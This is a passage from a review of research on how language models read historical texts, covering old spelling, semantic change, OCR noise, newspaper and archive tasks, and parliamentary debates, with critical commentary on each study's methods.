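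The same correction probably reverses another of Levchenko's results. To find out how much of the difficulty came from spelling, Levchenko made a third version of the 1687 preface, changing only ſ to s. Mean perplexity rose from 174.8 to 194.0, whereas full modernisation lowered it to 53.4. Levchenko suggests that the mixture of modern letters and archaic words confused the model, and warns that partial modernisation can do harm.

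But bits per token rose by only 2%, from 7.45 to 7.60. If the change also cut the number of tokens by more than 2%, the total surprise fell. Replacing ſ cut the number of tokens by about 15% to 18% with OpenAI's tokeniser, so the total very likely fell with Qwen's tokeniser too. The full modernisation lowered perplexity much further, which supports Levchenko's broader point that old words and sentence structure are a large part of the difficulty.

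### How much of the effect is due to age?

The modern Italian sentences may be unusually easy to predict because GPT-5-mini wrote them. It tends to choose common phrasing, to which other models also assign high probability. Levchenko wanted a standardised baseline for this reason, but it can inflate the ratios.

Manzoni's novel gives some idea of the size of the problem. Its ratio is 1.70, well above the Russian one, even though it has no token inflation and was probably in the model's training data. If rewriting by GPT-5-mini accounted for all of that, dividing 2.42 by 1.70 would leave a factor of only about 1.4 for the language of the 17th century. The true figure could be higher, because Manzoni's Italian is itself old, or lower, because the model's familiarity with the novel makes the original easier to predict. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite present-day Italian sentences would show how much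 perplexity falls when there is nothing to modernise.

The contrast with Russian is also less clear than it looks, because the Italian rewriting changed vocabulary and syntax as well as spelling. If the modern Russian versions changed little except the spelling, their ratio would be smaller regardless of which features of the old texts caused the model's difficulty.

As a remedy, Levchenko then tested adding a sentence before the old text to identify it as 17th-century Italian. Perplexity fell by 58% on average, with drops of about 65% for four of the books and 43% for the academic preface. For Russian it fell by 17%.

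The Italian result is impressive, but only the old versions were given the prompt. A 58% fall would take their mean perplexity from 115.5 to about 49, slightly below that of the modern versions. Any Italian sentence placed first would help the model predict the opening words of both the old and modern versions. Without a neutral sentence as a control, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the date. In the Russian set, the prompt lowered perplexity to about 32, below the modern level, but the total surprise was still about 20% higher than for the modern versions because of the extra tokens.

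A model can interpret a text correctly despite high perplexity, so Levchenko also compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent a text's content. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The old and modern versions had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 in all three sets with all three embedding models, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for random baselines. Levchenko concludes that libraries can safely use such models to search old texts without modernising them first.

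This shows that the models can identify what an old sentence is about, which is most of what search requires, but not that they understand it. A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words and often have similar embeddings. A stricter test would check whether an old sentence's embedding is closer to that of its modern version than to that of a version with one crucial word changed.

### Larger models on real tasks

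A model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the best models now handle old spelling very well. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine tasks, several of them on historical English. One task was to modernise the spelling of single words from 15 texts written between 1500 and 1650, changing "fallynge" to "falling" but leaving "hath" alone.

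The best model, GLM-5.2, got 97.98% of 7,489 words right. That score overstates how well it corrects spelling, because 5,548 of the words needed no change and a program that did nothing would have scored 74%. Even if all of the model's roughly 150 errors fell on the other 1,941 words, it would have corrected 92% of those words. Some of the errors are debatable. The model changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter", which is the correct modern spelling but broke an instruction to leave names alone, and "Gayle" could become either "gaol" or "jail".

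Old spelling used to cause the most trouble in writing by people with little schooling. Tichý and colleagues had models assign a detailed grammatical category to each word in 15 letters from 1690 to 1784, by writers ranging from paupers to nobles. On a letter by a lower-class woman, the older tagging program CLAWS had reached 77.4% accuracy, and the best of several smaller language models tuned for the task had reached 84.2%. The best model in the new test reached 96.3%, close to its average for all the letters.

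The models did well on still older text. In Middle English, "loues" can be a form of "loaf" or of "love", and nearly every model chose correctly between such readings more than 95% of the time. The best exceeded 99%, which matched a professor of Middle English and beat a postgraduate student, who scored 93%. In Old English, where the task was to decide whether an ambiguous noun was singular or plural, the best models reached about 98% but a 27-billion-parameter model reached only 61%, so results from small models can badly understate what large ones can do.

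The models had a lot of help with these tasks. Tichý and colleagues marked the word in question, supplied the surrounding text and often added the date, the dialect or grammatical information. The texts are also well known to scholars, so the models may have been trained on them. The results show that old spelling is no longer much of an obstacle for a strong model with clear instructions. They are weaker evidence of whether it can follow an argument or detect a tone.

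In one of two tests of tone in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite 200 modern texts in the style of earlier and earlier periods. People had labelled each text with an emotion, such as anger or joy. A small encoder model that was 82% accurate on the originals did steadily worse as the style became more archaic.

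Johansen and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate, because an imitation of old prose is probably easier for a model than the real thing. But the estimate could also overstate the difficulty, because rewriting a blunt modern message as formal 17th-century prose may weaken the emotion, so that the original label no longer fits.

Johansen and colleagues' second test used 200 real paragraphs from 17th-century English books. GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers' labels 94% of the time on six emotions, but its macro-F1 was only 0.69 for the emotions and 0.60 for irony. Agreement was high partly because most paragraphs don't express any given emotion. The researchers also read two paragraphs closely and found that GPT-5.5 had missed the historical context and misread the rhetoric.

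That is good evidence that historians should check such labels, but not that the age of the language caused the errors. The closely related GPT-5.4 had a macro-F1 of just 0.50 on the modern texts, where it had to choose one emotion from a list. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the 0.69 has no baseline without modern paragraphs labelled in the same way.

### Words that keep their spelling and change their meaning

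"Nice" once meant foolish, and a "boor" was a peasant. Correcting the spelling does not resolve such changes in meaning, and a full modernisation hides them by replacing the words. Researchers need other tests of whether a model's interpretation and choice of words fit the period.

In *The Latin Language Evolved Over Time, Masked Models Disregard That*, Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov (2025) examined word choice by testing seven Latin encoder models that can fill in a missing word. They took the 1,000 most frequent words of the first century BC and the 1,000 most frequent words of Neo-Latin (15th century onwards) from a collection of Latin texts with known dates. They scored each word between +1 (typical of Classical Latin) and −1 (typical of Neo-Latin). "Senatus" (senate) scores 0.98, "et" (and) 0 and "dei" (of God) −0.95.

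They then hid a word in each of 5,000 strongly Classical and 5,000 strongly Neo-Latin sentences. To calculate a model's bias on a sentence, they multiplied the score of each word it proposed by the probability it gave that word, then added the results. If a model gave "senatus" and "dei" a probability of 0.3 each, the bias would be 0.3 × 0.98 − 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.01. A model that adapted to the period should have a clearly positive bias on the Classical sentences and a clearly negative bias on the Neo-Latin sentences.

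Cuscito and colleagues found biases close to zero for both periods. The differences between models were statistically significant but small. One model, whose only Latin training text was probably the Latin Wikipedia, written in this century, did relatively well on the Classical sentences. The researchers think the results were neutral mainly because developers mix texts from all periods when they train Latin models.

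The scoring also pushes results towards zero. Cuscito and colleagues gave the original word a score of zero because many of the sentences were probably in the models' training data. A model that gives the original word a probability of 90% can therefore have a bias of at most 0.1, however well it has learned the period's language. Common words such as "in" also score about zero. The same three researchers had earlier tried the method on 60 English sentences in *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?* (2024). They report that historical English models were less neutral than the Latin ones, but part of that difference comes from the change in scoring.

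Large generative models can show a similar preference for current words. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to reproduce entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. For the heading about the right-hand side, Roget lists words such as "dexter" and "starboard". The model gave "adroitness", "deftness" and other words for skill, a sense the heading did not have in 1911. It also produced none of the words that the 1911 edition marks as obsolete. But a model that doesn't write "dexter" may still read it correctly, just as people understand many words they never use.

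Language models do better on tests of reading. *Inspicio* (Ciletti, 2026) had them interpret 150 verbs of perception in Latin and Ancient Greek, such as "video", which can mean either "see" or "understand". The model translated the sentence containing the verb twice, once literally and once freely, and wrote up to three definitions of the verb. A search program then looked for matching senses in an English dictionary database. For 96% of the verbs, the best combination of models put the sense that two linguists had agreed on among the program's first 50 suggestions.

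On a larger and more varied set of Latin and Greek verbs of motion the figure was 82%, and on 100 Italian verbs from the late Middle Ages to the present it was 91%. The program was allowed fifty suggestions, so these figures don't mean that it picks the right sense that often. But Ciletti reports that when the program failed, the language model had rarely misunderstood the sentence. More often, its definition was reasonable but closer to a neighbouring entry in a database that makes very fine distinctions.

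Prompted models also do better than older methods at tracking how a word's meaning changes across periods. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to collect every use of a word, turn each into an embedding with an encoder model and measure how far the embeddings move between periods. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) compares an encoder with prompted models on ten words that have slang senses, such as "salty" and "germ". In one of its three periods, GPT-4o with a few examples in the prompt matched 90% of the senses exactly, while the encoder matched 40%. The gap is large, but ten words are too few to estimate it precisely.

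Further progress is hard to measure because people disagree about meaning too. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) had models and experts judge whether scientific terms had changed their meaning, and the experts agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with the models. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between annotators was only about 0.52 for English and 0.60 for German in SemEval-2020 Task 1, the most widely used benchmark. It also found that the benchmark lists the German word "Seminar" as unchanged, although the word had come to mean a course as well as a university department.

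*HALTT* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks also rarely include words that gain or lose a hateful meaning. These words are among the most important cases for political texts, because a model that reads a once neutral name for a group as an insult will find hostility where the writer expressed none.

### Separating scanning errors from old language

A change in print quality can look like a change in a word's meaning. Phan-Tat and colleagues checked the first 100 lines of each period in the SemEval benchmark and counted 212 OCR errors in the earlier Swedish texts and 90 in the later ones. An encoder will find different neighbours for a word in the two periods partly because the scanning software garbled more of them in the earlier texts. The Latin texts, which editors had partly corrected by hand, had almost no OCR errors.

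A clean text of similar age can serve as a control for measuring scanning errors. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does this for a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. A program flags words that look corrupted, for example because they contain a digit or have four or more letters and no vowel. It flagged 1.83% of the words in scanned books and 0.26% in a library of carefully transcribed ones. The second figure is the rate of false alarms, which leaves 1.57% for real scanning errors. This is probably an underestimate, since the program misses errors that look like ordinary words.

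Researchers measure the harm from OCR noise by running the same task on clean and noisy versions of a passage. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on about 60,000 questions on old English, French and German texts. Each model answered every question twice, once with the raw OCR text and once with a corrected version. With the raw text, the share of replies that contained the expected answer fell by 8% to 15% in English, about 20% in French and 59% to 66% in German, relative to the score on corrected text.

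The German figure is unreliable. A language model wrote the questions from the corrected text, and native speakers who rated a sample gave the German answers an average of 1.6 out of 5 for correctness. Piryani and colleagues blame errors that remained in the supposedly clean German text. Most of the "corrected" English passages also came from a model, GPT-3.5. In the most trustworthy comparison, which covers only 513 questions on 83 English passages that people had corrected, the share fell from 58% to 46%.

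Some of that loss may come from strict scoring rather than a failure of understanding. In one German example, a model named the right man but copied a misprint in his title, "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor). A strict comparison with the expected answer counts such a reply as wrong, even though a reader would accept it.

Having a model clean up the text first gave mixed results. On the 513 questions, exact matches rose from 9.4% with raw text to 12.3% with text corrected by Gemma 2, but the share of replies containing the expected answer fell from 46% to 43%. A stronger model than Gemma 2, which dates from 2024, might do better. A model that corrects a text can also replace a rare old word or name with a common modern one, which loses information.

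Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, argues that scanning errors and archaic language need different treatment. Removing a scanning error brings the text closer to what the writer wrote, whereas standardising an old spelling or idiom changes the writer's own words and can erase evidence that a historian wants.

Testing a model on the raw OCR text, an accurate transcription and a modernised version of each passage would separate the effect of scanning errors from that of old language. The difference between the first two scores measures the effect of the scanning errors, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the old language. Piryani and colleagues had only the first two versions, and Levchenko had only the last two.

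Errors in training text also cause problems. More than 85% of the original training collection for Latin BERT, one of the seven models in the Latin study, came from automatically scanned books in the Internet Archive. The model may have learned a good deal about Latin, but it had also learned the scanner's mistakes, and it proposed misspelt words so often that Cuscito and colleagues left it out of their statistical comparison.

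### Reading the page image

A model can avoid a faulty transcription by working from an image of the page. An early example is PHD, an encoder from Borenstein's thesis. It was trained to fill in hidden patches in images of historical documents, and it never turns the page into tokens. Many current general models also accept images, so a historian can give them a scan.

Working from the image also causes errors, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the letters or misunderstood the words. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) separates these by testing the model on the same question from plain text, from an image of that text, and from the model's own transcription of the image. A model that does well with plain text but badly with its own transcription is misreading the image. If it does well with its transcription but badly with the image, it can read the words but doesn't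 use them properly when they are in an image. The study used clean black text on a white background, which is much easier to read than a stained newspaper page.

*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) found that, for some tasks on modern documents, answers from the image were much better than answers from OCR text, even with better OCR software. Its documents, such as forms and receipts, depend heavily on layout, as does a six-column newspaper page. A page of a novel does not, so the advantage may not carry over to all historical texts.

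Libraries can also use these models to produce better transcriptions. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that does this for part of the Boston Public Library's newspaper collection. Reading the pages is still its slowest step, and the model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same tokens.

Repetition is easier to spot than a model replacing a word it cannot read with one that fits the sentence. Levchenko warns that models working on old books can introduce anachronisms or make a text look older than it is. "Ageht-Gwnerai" is obviously a scanning error, but a wrong word with correct spelling would pass the checks used on the Polish collection, and only a comparison with the page itself would catch it.

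## Finding information in historical newspapers and archives

People usually consult old newspapers and archives to answer questions, such as when a loose clipping was published or whether a merchant was ever in a certain town. Researchers can use such questions to test language models whenever the text or its catalogue entry contains the answer.

### Dating, locating and completing a clipping

*Challenging America* (Pokrywka, Graliński and colleagues, 2022) sets three tasks using clippings from Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's online newspaper collection. A model has to date a clipping, give the latitude and longitude of the newspaper's place of publication, or fill in a word missing from the middle of the text. The clippings date from 1798 to 1963, average 324 words and still contain OCR errors. The catalogue supplied the dates and places, so the training set could include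 432,000 clippings without any labelling by hand.

The main baselines used RoBERTa, an encoder model trained on modern English, in two sizes. Pokrywka and colleagues fine-tuned it to date and locate texts, and used it without fine-tuning to predict the missing word. They also trained a model of the smaller size from scratch on Chronicling America.

| Model | Parameters | Dating error | Location error | Perplexity on missing word |
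|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the training set | – | 31.5 years | 1,321 km | – |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 12.1 years | 827 km | 72.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 8.2 years | 651 km | 52.6 |
| Trained on old newspapers | 125 million | 10.8 years | – | 56.6 |

The model trained on old newspapers did better than the modern model of the same size. A second version of the newspaper model, which also received the date of each clipping, reached a perplexity of 53.8. But the larger modern model beat both versions, so nearly tripling the number of parameters helped at least as much as switching to text from the right period.

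A model may score well at dating clippings without having learned how English changed, because a clipping that mentions "1902" was probably printed around that year. The best models had the most trouble with older clippings, heavy OCR noise and places in the far west.

Pokrywka and colleagues put all issues of a newspaper into either the training set or the test set, so that a model can't recognise a test newspaper from its training. But a test clipping could still be an agency report that a newspaper in the training set also printed.

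Pokrywka and colleagues hoped that their tasks would lead to a historical counterpart of GLUE, a collection of tasks that researchers used to compare models of modern English. They reserved enough clippings for five more tasks. But the later tests described below each have their own archive, task and scoring, so it is hard to tell whether a model that is good at one would be good at another.

### Training on old text or adapting a modern model

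Training a historical encoder from scratch takes a lot of compute, and old text is scarce. Continuing to train a modern model on old text takes less compute.

In *MacBERTh*, Manjavacas and Fonteyn (2021) introduced an English encoder trained from scratch on 3.9 billion words from 1450 to 1950. In a follow-up, *Adapting vs. Pre-Training Language Models for Historical Languages*, they compared it with a modern BERT that they had trained further on the same collection. The two models have the same architecture, so they differ mainly in whether they started from modern English.

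MacBERTh did better than the other models at tagging parts of speech, distinguishing the senses of a word, filling gaps and dating single sentences, though mostly by small margins. Its dates were off by about 50 years on average, a little under 10 years better than the others. The differences were negligible for finding place names in British newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries.

Manjavacas and Fonteyn suspect that the tokeniser puts adapted models at a disadvantage. These models keep one designed for modern English, which may split old spellings into pieces that carry little information. If the tokeniser were the only cause, MacBERTh's advantage should shrink as spelling becomes modern. It does when the task is to identify the sense of a noun, verb or adjective, where all the models converge in the 18th century. But when the task is to date sentences, most of the advantage is in those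 from after 1750, so the tokeniser can't be the only cause.

One result from the earlier paper limits what can be concluded about any of these encoders' knowledge of old English. The models read two quotations from the *Oxford English Dictionary* that contained the same word and had to decide whether it had the same sense in both. MacBERTh was right 94.5% of the time for words seen in fine-tuning but only 63.0% for new words, where guessing would give about 50%. A multilingual BERT trained on modern Wikipedia articles scored 62.1% on the new words. Fine-tuning evidently taught the models a lot about particular words and much less about how to compare senses in general.

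### Events in the records of the Dutch East India Company

The Dutch East India Company left more than five million handwritten pages, which software has transcribed with many errors. Verkijk and colleagues fine-tuned encoders to mark every token that refers to an event of interest to historians, such as a ship's departure or a mutiny. Their 107 labelled pages come from 15 documents written between 1618 and 1777, and about one token in twelve refers to an event.

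They held out each document in turn and fine-tuned on the other 14. They repeated every run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during fine-tuning. Six encoders, 15 documents and five seeds made 450 fine-tuned models. For reference, they also trained a new encoder, GloBERTise, from scratch on 6 GB of text from the archive.

| Model | Pretraining text | Parameters | F1 for events | Standard deviation between seeds |
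|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTje | Modern Dutch | 109 million | 0.45 | 0.021 |
| RobBERT | Modern Dutch | 117 million | 0.45 | 0.030 |
| XLM-R | Modern, many languages | 279 million | 0.46 | 0.037 |
| GysBERT-v2 | Dutch from 1500 to 1950, plus the archive | 110 million | 0.48 | 0.022 |
| GysBERT | Dutch from 1500 to 1950 | 110 million | 0.49 | 0.027 |
| mBERT | Modern, many languages | 179 million | 0.50 | 0.021 |
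| GloBERTise | The archive only | 117 million | 0.56 | 0.021 |

*Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better* bases its claim about size on XLM-R. XLM-R is the largest model and was trained on 2.5 terabytes of text, but it scored below mBERT and well below GloBERTise.

This evidence is weak. All seven models are tiny by current standards, and XLM-R and mBERT differ in training text, training method and tokeniser as well as in size. Most of XLM-R's extra parameters store its larger vocabulary, and the two models have the same number of layers and the same width. The two RoBERTa models in *Challenging America* are a better test of size because they share a design and a training collection. The larger one was clearly better at all three tasks.

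The scores also vary by chance. mBERT and XLM-R differ by 0.04, about the standard deviation of XLM-R's scores across seeds, so a single run of each could easily have reversed their order. Each score in the table is an average over 75 runs, which makes the 0.04 gap more reliable than a gap between single runs. Gaps of 0.01, such as the one between mBERT and GysBERT, mean very little. Verkijk and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training rounds for every model, and acknowledge that other settings might have changed the results.

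The claim about time has better support, since the model trained on the archive beat all the others. But if the age of the language were the main obstacle, BERTje, a model of modern Dutch, should do worst on the earliest documents, and it scored 0.58 on the document from 1618 and 0.39 on the one from 1777. BERTje, mBERT and GloBERTise all had their best result on a document from 1707 and their worst on one from 1713. Verkijk and colleagues found no clear pattern by date and suggest that subject matter may explain the differences. However, all 15 documents are centuries older than BERTje's training text, so the whole archive could be about equally unfamiliar to it.

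The scores of the historical models suggest that genre matters at least as much as period. GysBERT, which was trained on four and a half centuries of Dutch, mostly newspapers, books and journals, scored only 0.04 higher than the modern Dutch models. GloBERTise, trained only on the company's own papers, scored 0.11 higher. But GysBERT-v2, which added the archive to GysBERT's training text, scored no better than GysBERT. Verkijk and colleagues mention two possible reasons, that the GysBERT models ignore capital letters and that their developers filtered out very noisy text.

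Even GloBERTise found only half of the event tokens, although its training text covered the archive and so very probably included the test pages, without their labels. Unfamiliar Dutch therefore cannot explain most of what the models missed. The causes must also include the small number of labelled pages, errors in the transcriptions, and the difficulty of deciding what counts as an event, on which the historians often disagreed.

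As a control, Verkijk and colleagues fine-tuned three English encoders on the same Dutch pages. RoBERTa scored 0.32, close to the 0.34 of a hand-built list of event words, while BERT and MacBERTh scored 0.08 and 0.10. MacBERTh's training on historical English did not help it with historical Dutch. The English models' low scores support the view that mBERT did well because it was trained on many languages, including Dutch.

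### Large prompted models on people and places

HIPE, a series of shared tasks, provides a more recent comparison because teams with very different systems work on the same texts. In the 2020 and 2022 rounds, the systems had to find names in historical documents and link them to database entries. In the 2026 round, they had to determine whether a text shows that a person was at a place. *Overview of HIPE-2026* (Opitz, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 17 teams.

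One test item, from the *Putnam County Herald* of 29 January 1920, announces the sale of a house in Tennessee. It opens with the name of a court clerk, Tom Scarlett, and continues in the first person ("I will"). The "I" who will hold the sale is the sheriff, L. F. Miller, whose name appears only at the end. To place Miller in the county, a system has to connect him with that "I", which is much closer to Scarlett's name.

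For each pair of a person and a place, the system decides whether the person was there at some time before publication (true, probable or false) and whether the person was there within about the last month (true or false). The score is the average recall over the labels.

Some answers are debatable. The annotators took the notice as evidence that Scarlett was in Putnam County but not that he was in the town of Cookeville, because he could have been at another courthouse. But the notice mentions the courthouse in Cookeville, so "probable" would also be a reasonable answer.

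On newspapers in German, English and French, the best system, a large open-weight reasoning model given instructions but no fine-tuning, scored 0.748. GPT-5.5 with a few worked examples scored 0.700, the best encoder 0.595 and random guessing 0.405. One team tried both a generative model and an encoder, scoring 0.667 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.549 with a large version of XLM-R. In *CLEF HIPE-2026* (2026), published before the results, the organisers expected generative models to do well.

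But prompting alone did not always work well. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.582, a little below the best encoder. Another team's prompted model scored 0.465, slightly below its own simple rule based on the distance between the two names in the text.

The encoders were also at a disadvantage because people had labelled only 104 of the training articles and GPT-4.1 had labelled the rest. GPT-4.1 labelled 25% of the pairs in its part of the main training set "probable", while the human annotators used that label for 10% of theirs. An encoder that learned mainly from GPT-4.1's labels would therefore have learned a different standard from the one in the test. It is hard to say how much this matters, but "probable" was often the hardest label. When Opitz and colleagues counted it as "true", the best score rose to 0.842, though having fewer labels makes any test easier.

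The organisers also included a surprise test set of 30 extracts from French books dated 1542 to 1797, for which the teams had no training examples. Only the question about earlier presence applied. The system that won on newspapers scored 0.691 on the books, compared with 0.679 for the same question on French newspapers of the 19th and 20th centuries. GPT-5.5 scored 0.816 on the books. An XLM-R classifier scored 0.333, and its accuracy of 60.4% is the same as a program would get by answering "false" every time.

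So French that was centuries older was no harder for the strongest models, while at least one fine-tuned encoder failed completely. The comparison somewhat favors the books, which came from a scholarly collection and probably contained fewer transcription errors than the newspapers. They also include Rabelais's novels, which are so famous that the models were very likely trained on them and on a good deal of commentary about them.

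Given these results, the best current models would probably score higher on the Dutch archive. Verkijk and colleagues called prompted models unreliable for event detection, but the studies they cited date from 2023. A large model would still have to follow the project's own definition of an event and distinguish roughly 80 event types. The HIPE results suggest that such fine distinctions between labels cause more trouble than the old language.

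### Answering questions and finding the right page

In other tests, a model answers questions about an old newspaper. *ChroniclingAmericaQA* (Piryani, Mozafari and Jatowt, 2024) contains 487,000 questions on American papers from 1800 to 1920, such as "Who was sheriff of the county of Hanover?" GPT-3.5 corrected the OCR text, a program picked out names, dates and numbers as answers, and a smaller language model wrote a question for each. The tested model receives the passage along with the question.

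A small BERT model that had learned to answer questions on modern Wikipedia articles got 45% of the answers exactly right from corrected text. When the researchers instead fine-tuned BERT on questions from the old newspapers, it got 63%. The gain was 12 points instead of 19 on a more lenient score that gives credit for overlapping words, so part of what the model learned was probably where an answer should begin and end, rather than how to understand older English. To separate the two effects, researchers could generate questions from modern newspapers in the same way and fine-tune another copy on those.

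OCR noise lowered scores sharply in this test. With the raw text, the fine-tuned BERT's score fell from 63% to 39%. For the largest Llama 2 model, the share of replies containing the right answer fell from 48% to 6%. In the later MultiOCR-QA test by Piryani and colleagues, which took 10,000 of its 10,875 English questions from the same dataset, newer models lost only 8% to 15% of their score.

That looks like enormous progress, but the Llama 2 result is suspicious. A much smaller BERT still extracted 39% of the answers from the raw passages, so OCR errors can't have destroyed most of them. Something else, perhaps the prompt, probably caused much of the collapse.

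The questions also have faults. Chronicling America supplies its text by the page, and *American Stories* (2023) points out that this often scrambles headlines, articles and advertisements. Piryani, Mozafari and Jatowt cut the pages into passages of about 250 words, so a passage may begin in one article and end in an advertisement. One of their sample questions refers to "October 60, 1832". Six graduate students rated a sample of the questions and answers for readability, relevance and clarity, and gave an average of more than 4 out of 5, but they did not rate whether the answers were correct.

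In a real archive, the passage that answers a question must first be found. A common solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages whose embeddings are close to the query's and a language model answers from them. In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) tested the search step on 102,189 articles that the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979.

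Searches for articles about computers returned different results depending on which decade's vocabulary they used. Searches with 1970s terms, such as "Computer" and "EDV" (electronic data processing), returned no passages from the 1950s among the top 50, and 72% of the results came from the 1970s. With 1950s terms, such as "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain), 48% of the results came from the 1950s, twice that decade's share of the collection.

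This qualifies Levchenko's conclusion that libraries can safely search old texts without modernising them. Levchenko compared old and modern versions of the same sentence, which share most of their content. A historian who types "Computer" enters only the modern word, and a gap of two decades was enough for the search to miss older terms. Some of the difference is legitimate, however, because the terms don't all refer to the same things. "Minicomputer" was one of the 1970s terms, and minicomputers did not exist in 1950.

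A query that combined the vocabulary of all three decades gave a better balance, but only 4.2% of its results came from 1950 to 1954, a period that makes up 10.9% of the collection. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann therefore divide the collection into periods and retrieve the same number of passages from each. This guarantees that the early years appear in the results, but it also brings in some passages that match the query less well. A language model then scores each passage for relevance and generates a justification, so that the historian can overrule the score.

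In *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a system that searches documents and uses them to answer questions. They used two Chinese-language collections. One covers Fort Zeelandia, the Dutch East India Company's base in Taiwan, and the other is the gazette of Taiwan's provincial council. Adding catalogue information at an early stage improved both the search and the answers. The system still invented some answers and had difficulty with questions that involved time or several steps.

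### Judging tone in Slovene newspapers

Sentiment is harder to check than a date or a name because it depends on a reader's judgement. In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs*, Dobranić, Munda and colleagues (2026) studied how two Slovene dailies, one Catholic and conservative and the other liberal, portrayed groups such as Germans, Jews and Italians around 1900. To choose a model, they had annotators use the surrounding sentences to label 371 mentions of such groups as positive, negative or neutral. They then gave four instruction-following models a prompt in Slovene and the same passages, which contained OCR errors.

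| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 neutral | F1 negative | F1 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaMS3 (adapted to Slovene) | 12 billion | 0.695 | 0.538 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.679 | 0.555 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.485 | 0.459 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 7 billion | 0.253 | 0.244 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

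Dobranić and colleagues chose GaMS3 for its accuracy and its results on neutral mentions, which are by far the most common. The choice is defensible, but it is weak evidence that adapting a model to Slovene helps, because the difference in accuracy between GaMS3 and Gemma 3 is about six mentions out of 371, and Gemma 3 has the better macro-F1.

The accuracy figures also make the models look better than they are. The annotators labelled 287 of the mentions neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be right 77% of the time, more often than any of the four models. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.29, so macro-F1 is the more useful score here.

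For a historian, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. GaMS3 found 75% of the negative mentions, but only 35% of the mentions it labelled negative were negative. It found just 30% of the positive ones. These figures imply that it labelled about 94 mentions negative and 30 positive, a ratio of about three to one, while the annotators had labelled a nearly even 44 negative and 40 positive.

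Dobranić and colleagues warn that totals for the whole collection may under-represent positive portrayals. A count of hostile mentions from this model would make both newspapers look much more hostile than they were. Comparisons between the two newspapers, or between groups, are safer, provided the model makes the same errors in each.

It is unclear from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from the Slovene of 1900, how much from OCR errors and how much from sentiment itself. Judging the tone of a short passage about Germans or Jews is difficult in a modern newspaper too. All four models are also small. Large prompted models did much better than small ones in HIPE-2026, so a much larger model might also do much better on the same 371 mentions.

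## Labelling political speech across 150 years

Parliamentary records are well suited to testing language models across time because one institution produces and precisely dates them, and its members keep debating the same issues, such as immigration. People and models can therefore label passages from 1880 and 2020 using the same instructions.

### How much parliamentary language has changed

In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) measured how much the language of five parliamentary traditions has changed since their records began. Their collection holds 45 million documents in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish, the oldest from 1803. They ran sentences through four multilingual language models without further training, so the models were identical for every period.

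A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret one by one. A second program, called a crosscoder, rewrites them as a set of features, about a tenth of which are active at a time. All periods share one list of features, so a feature's activity in the 1870s is comparable with its activity in the 1970s. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers removed it and checked which of 23 labelling tasks suffered most, such as recognising tense or politeness. They then calculated the change since the first decade on record:

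change(t) = ‖u(t) − u(t₀)‖ / ‖u(t₀)‖

Here u(t) is the list of average feature activities in decade t, t₀ is the first decade, and the bars stand for length. For example, with two features averaging 3 and 4 in the first decade and 3 and 6 in a later one, the distance between the two lists is 2, the length of the first list is 5, and the change is 2/5 = 0.4.

German changed by 0.89 from 1867 to the present, with a marked rise that began around 1980. English peaked in the 1990s and ended at 0.62. From 1950 to 2020, which all five records cover, the figures were 0.43 for German and 0.35 for English. These numbers had a correlation of 0.72 with direct counts of features such as tense and subordinate clauses, compared with 0.29 for the models' raw numbers.

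Some of the measured change comes from the people who wrote the speeches down. One feature that peaked in the 19th century responds to English sentences such as "He thought it unwise to leave them permanently alienated", a reporter's third-person summary of the kind Hansard relied on until 1909. A feature from the early 20th century responds to the formula "asked the Minister whether", and one from the 1980s and 1990s responds to the more combative "Does he not agree that". So the kind of text changes with the period even within one institution.

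### Who counted as a migrant

The subject of a debate can change while its vocabulary stays the same. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) covers how members of the German parliament spoke about migrants between 1867 and 2025. The researchers searched the records for 32 word forms, including those for foreigners, refugees and immigrants, and found about 63,000 passages. Each passage contains the sentence with the search word and three sentences on each side.

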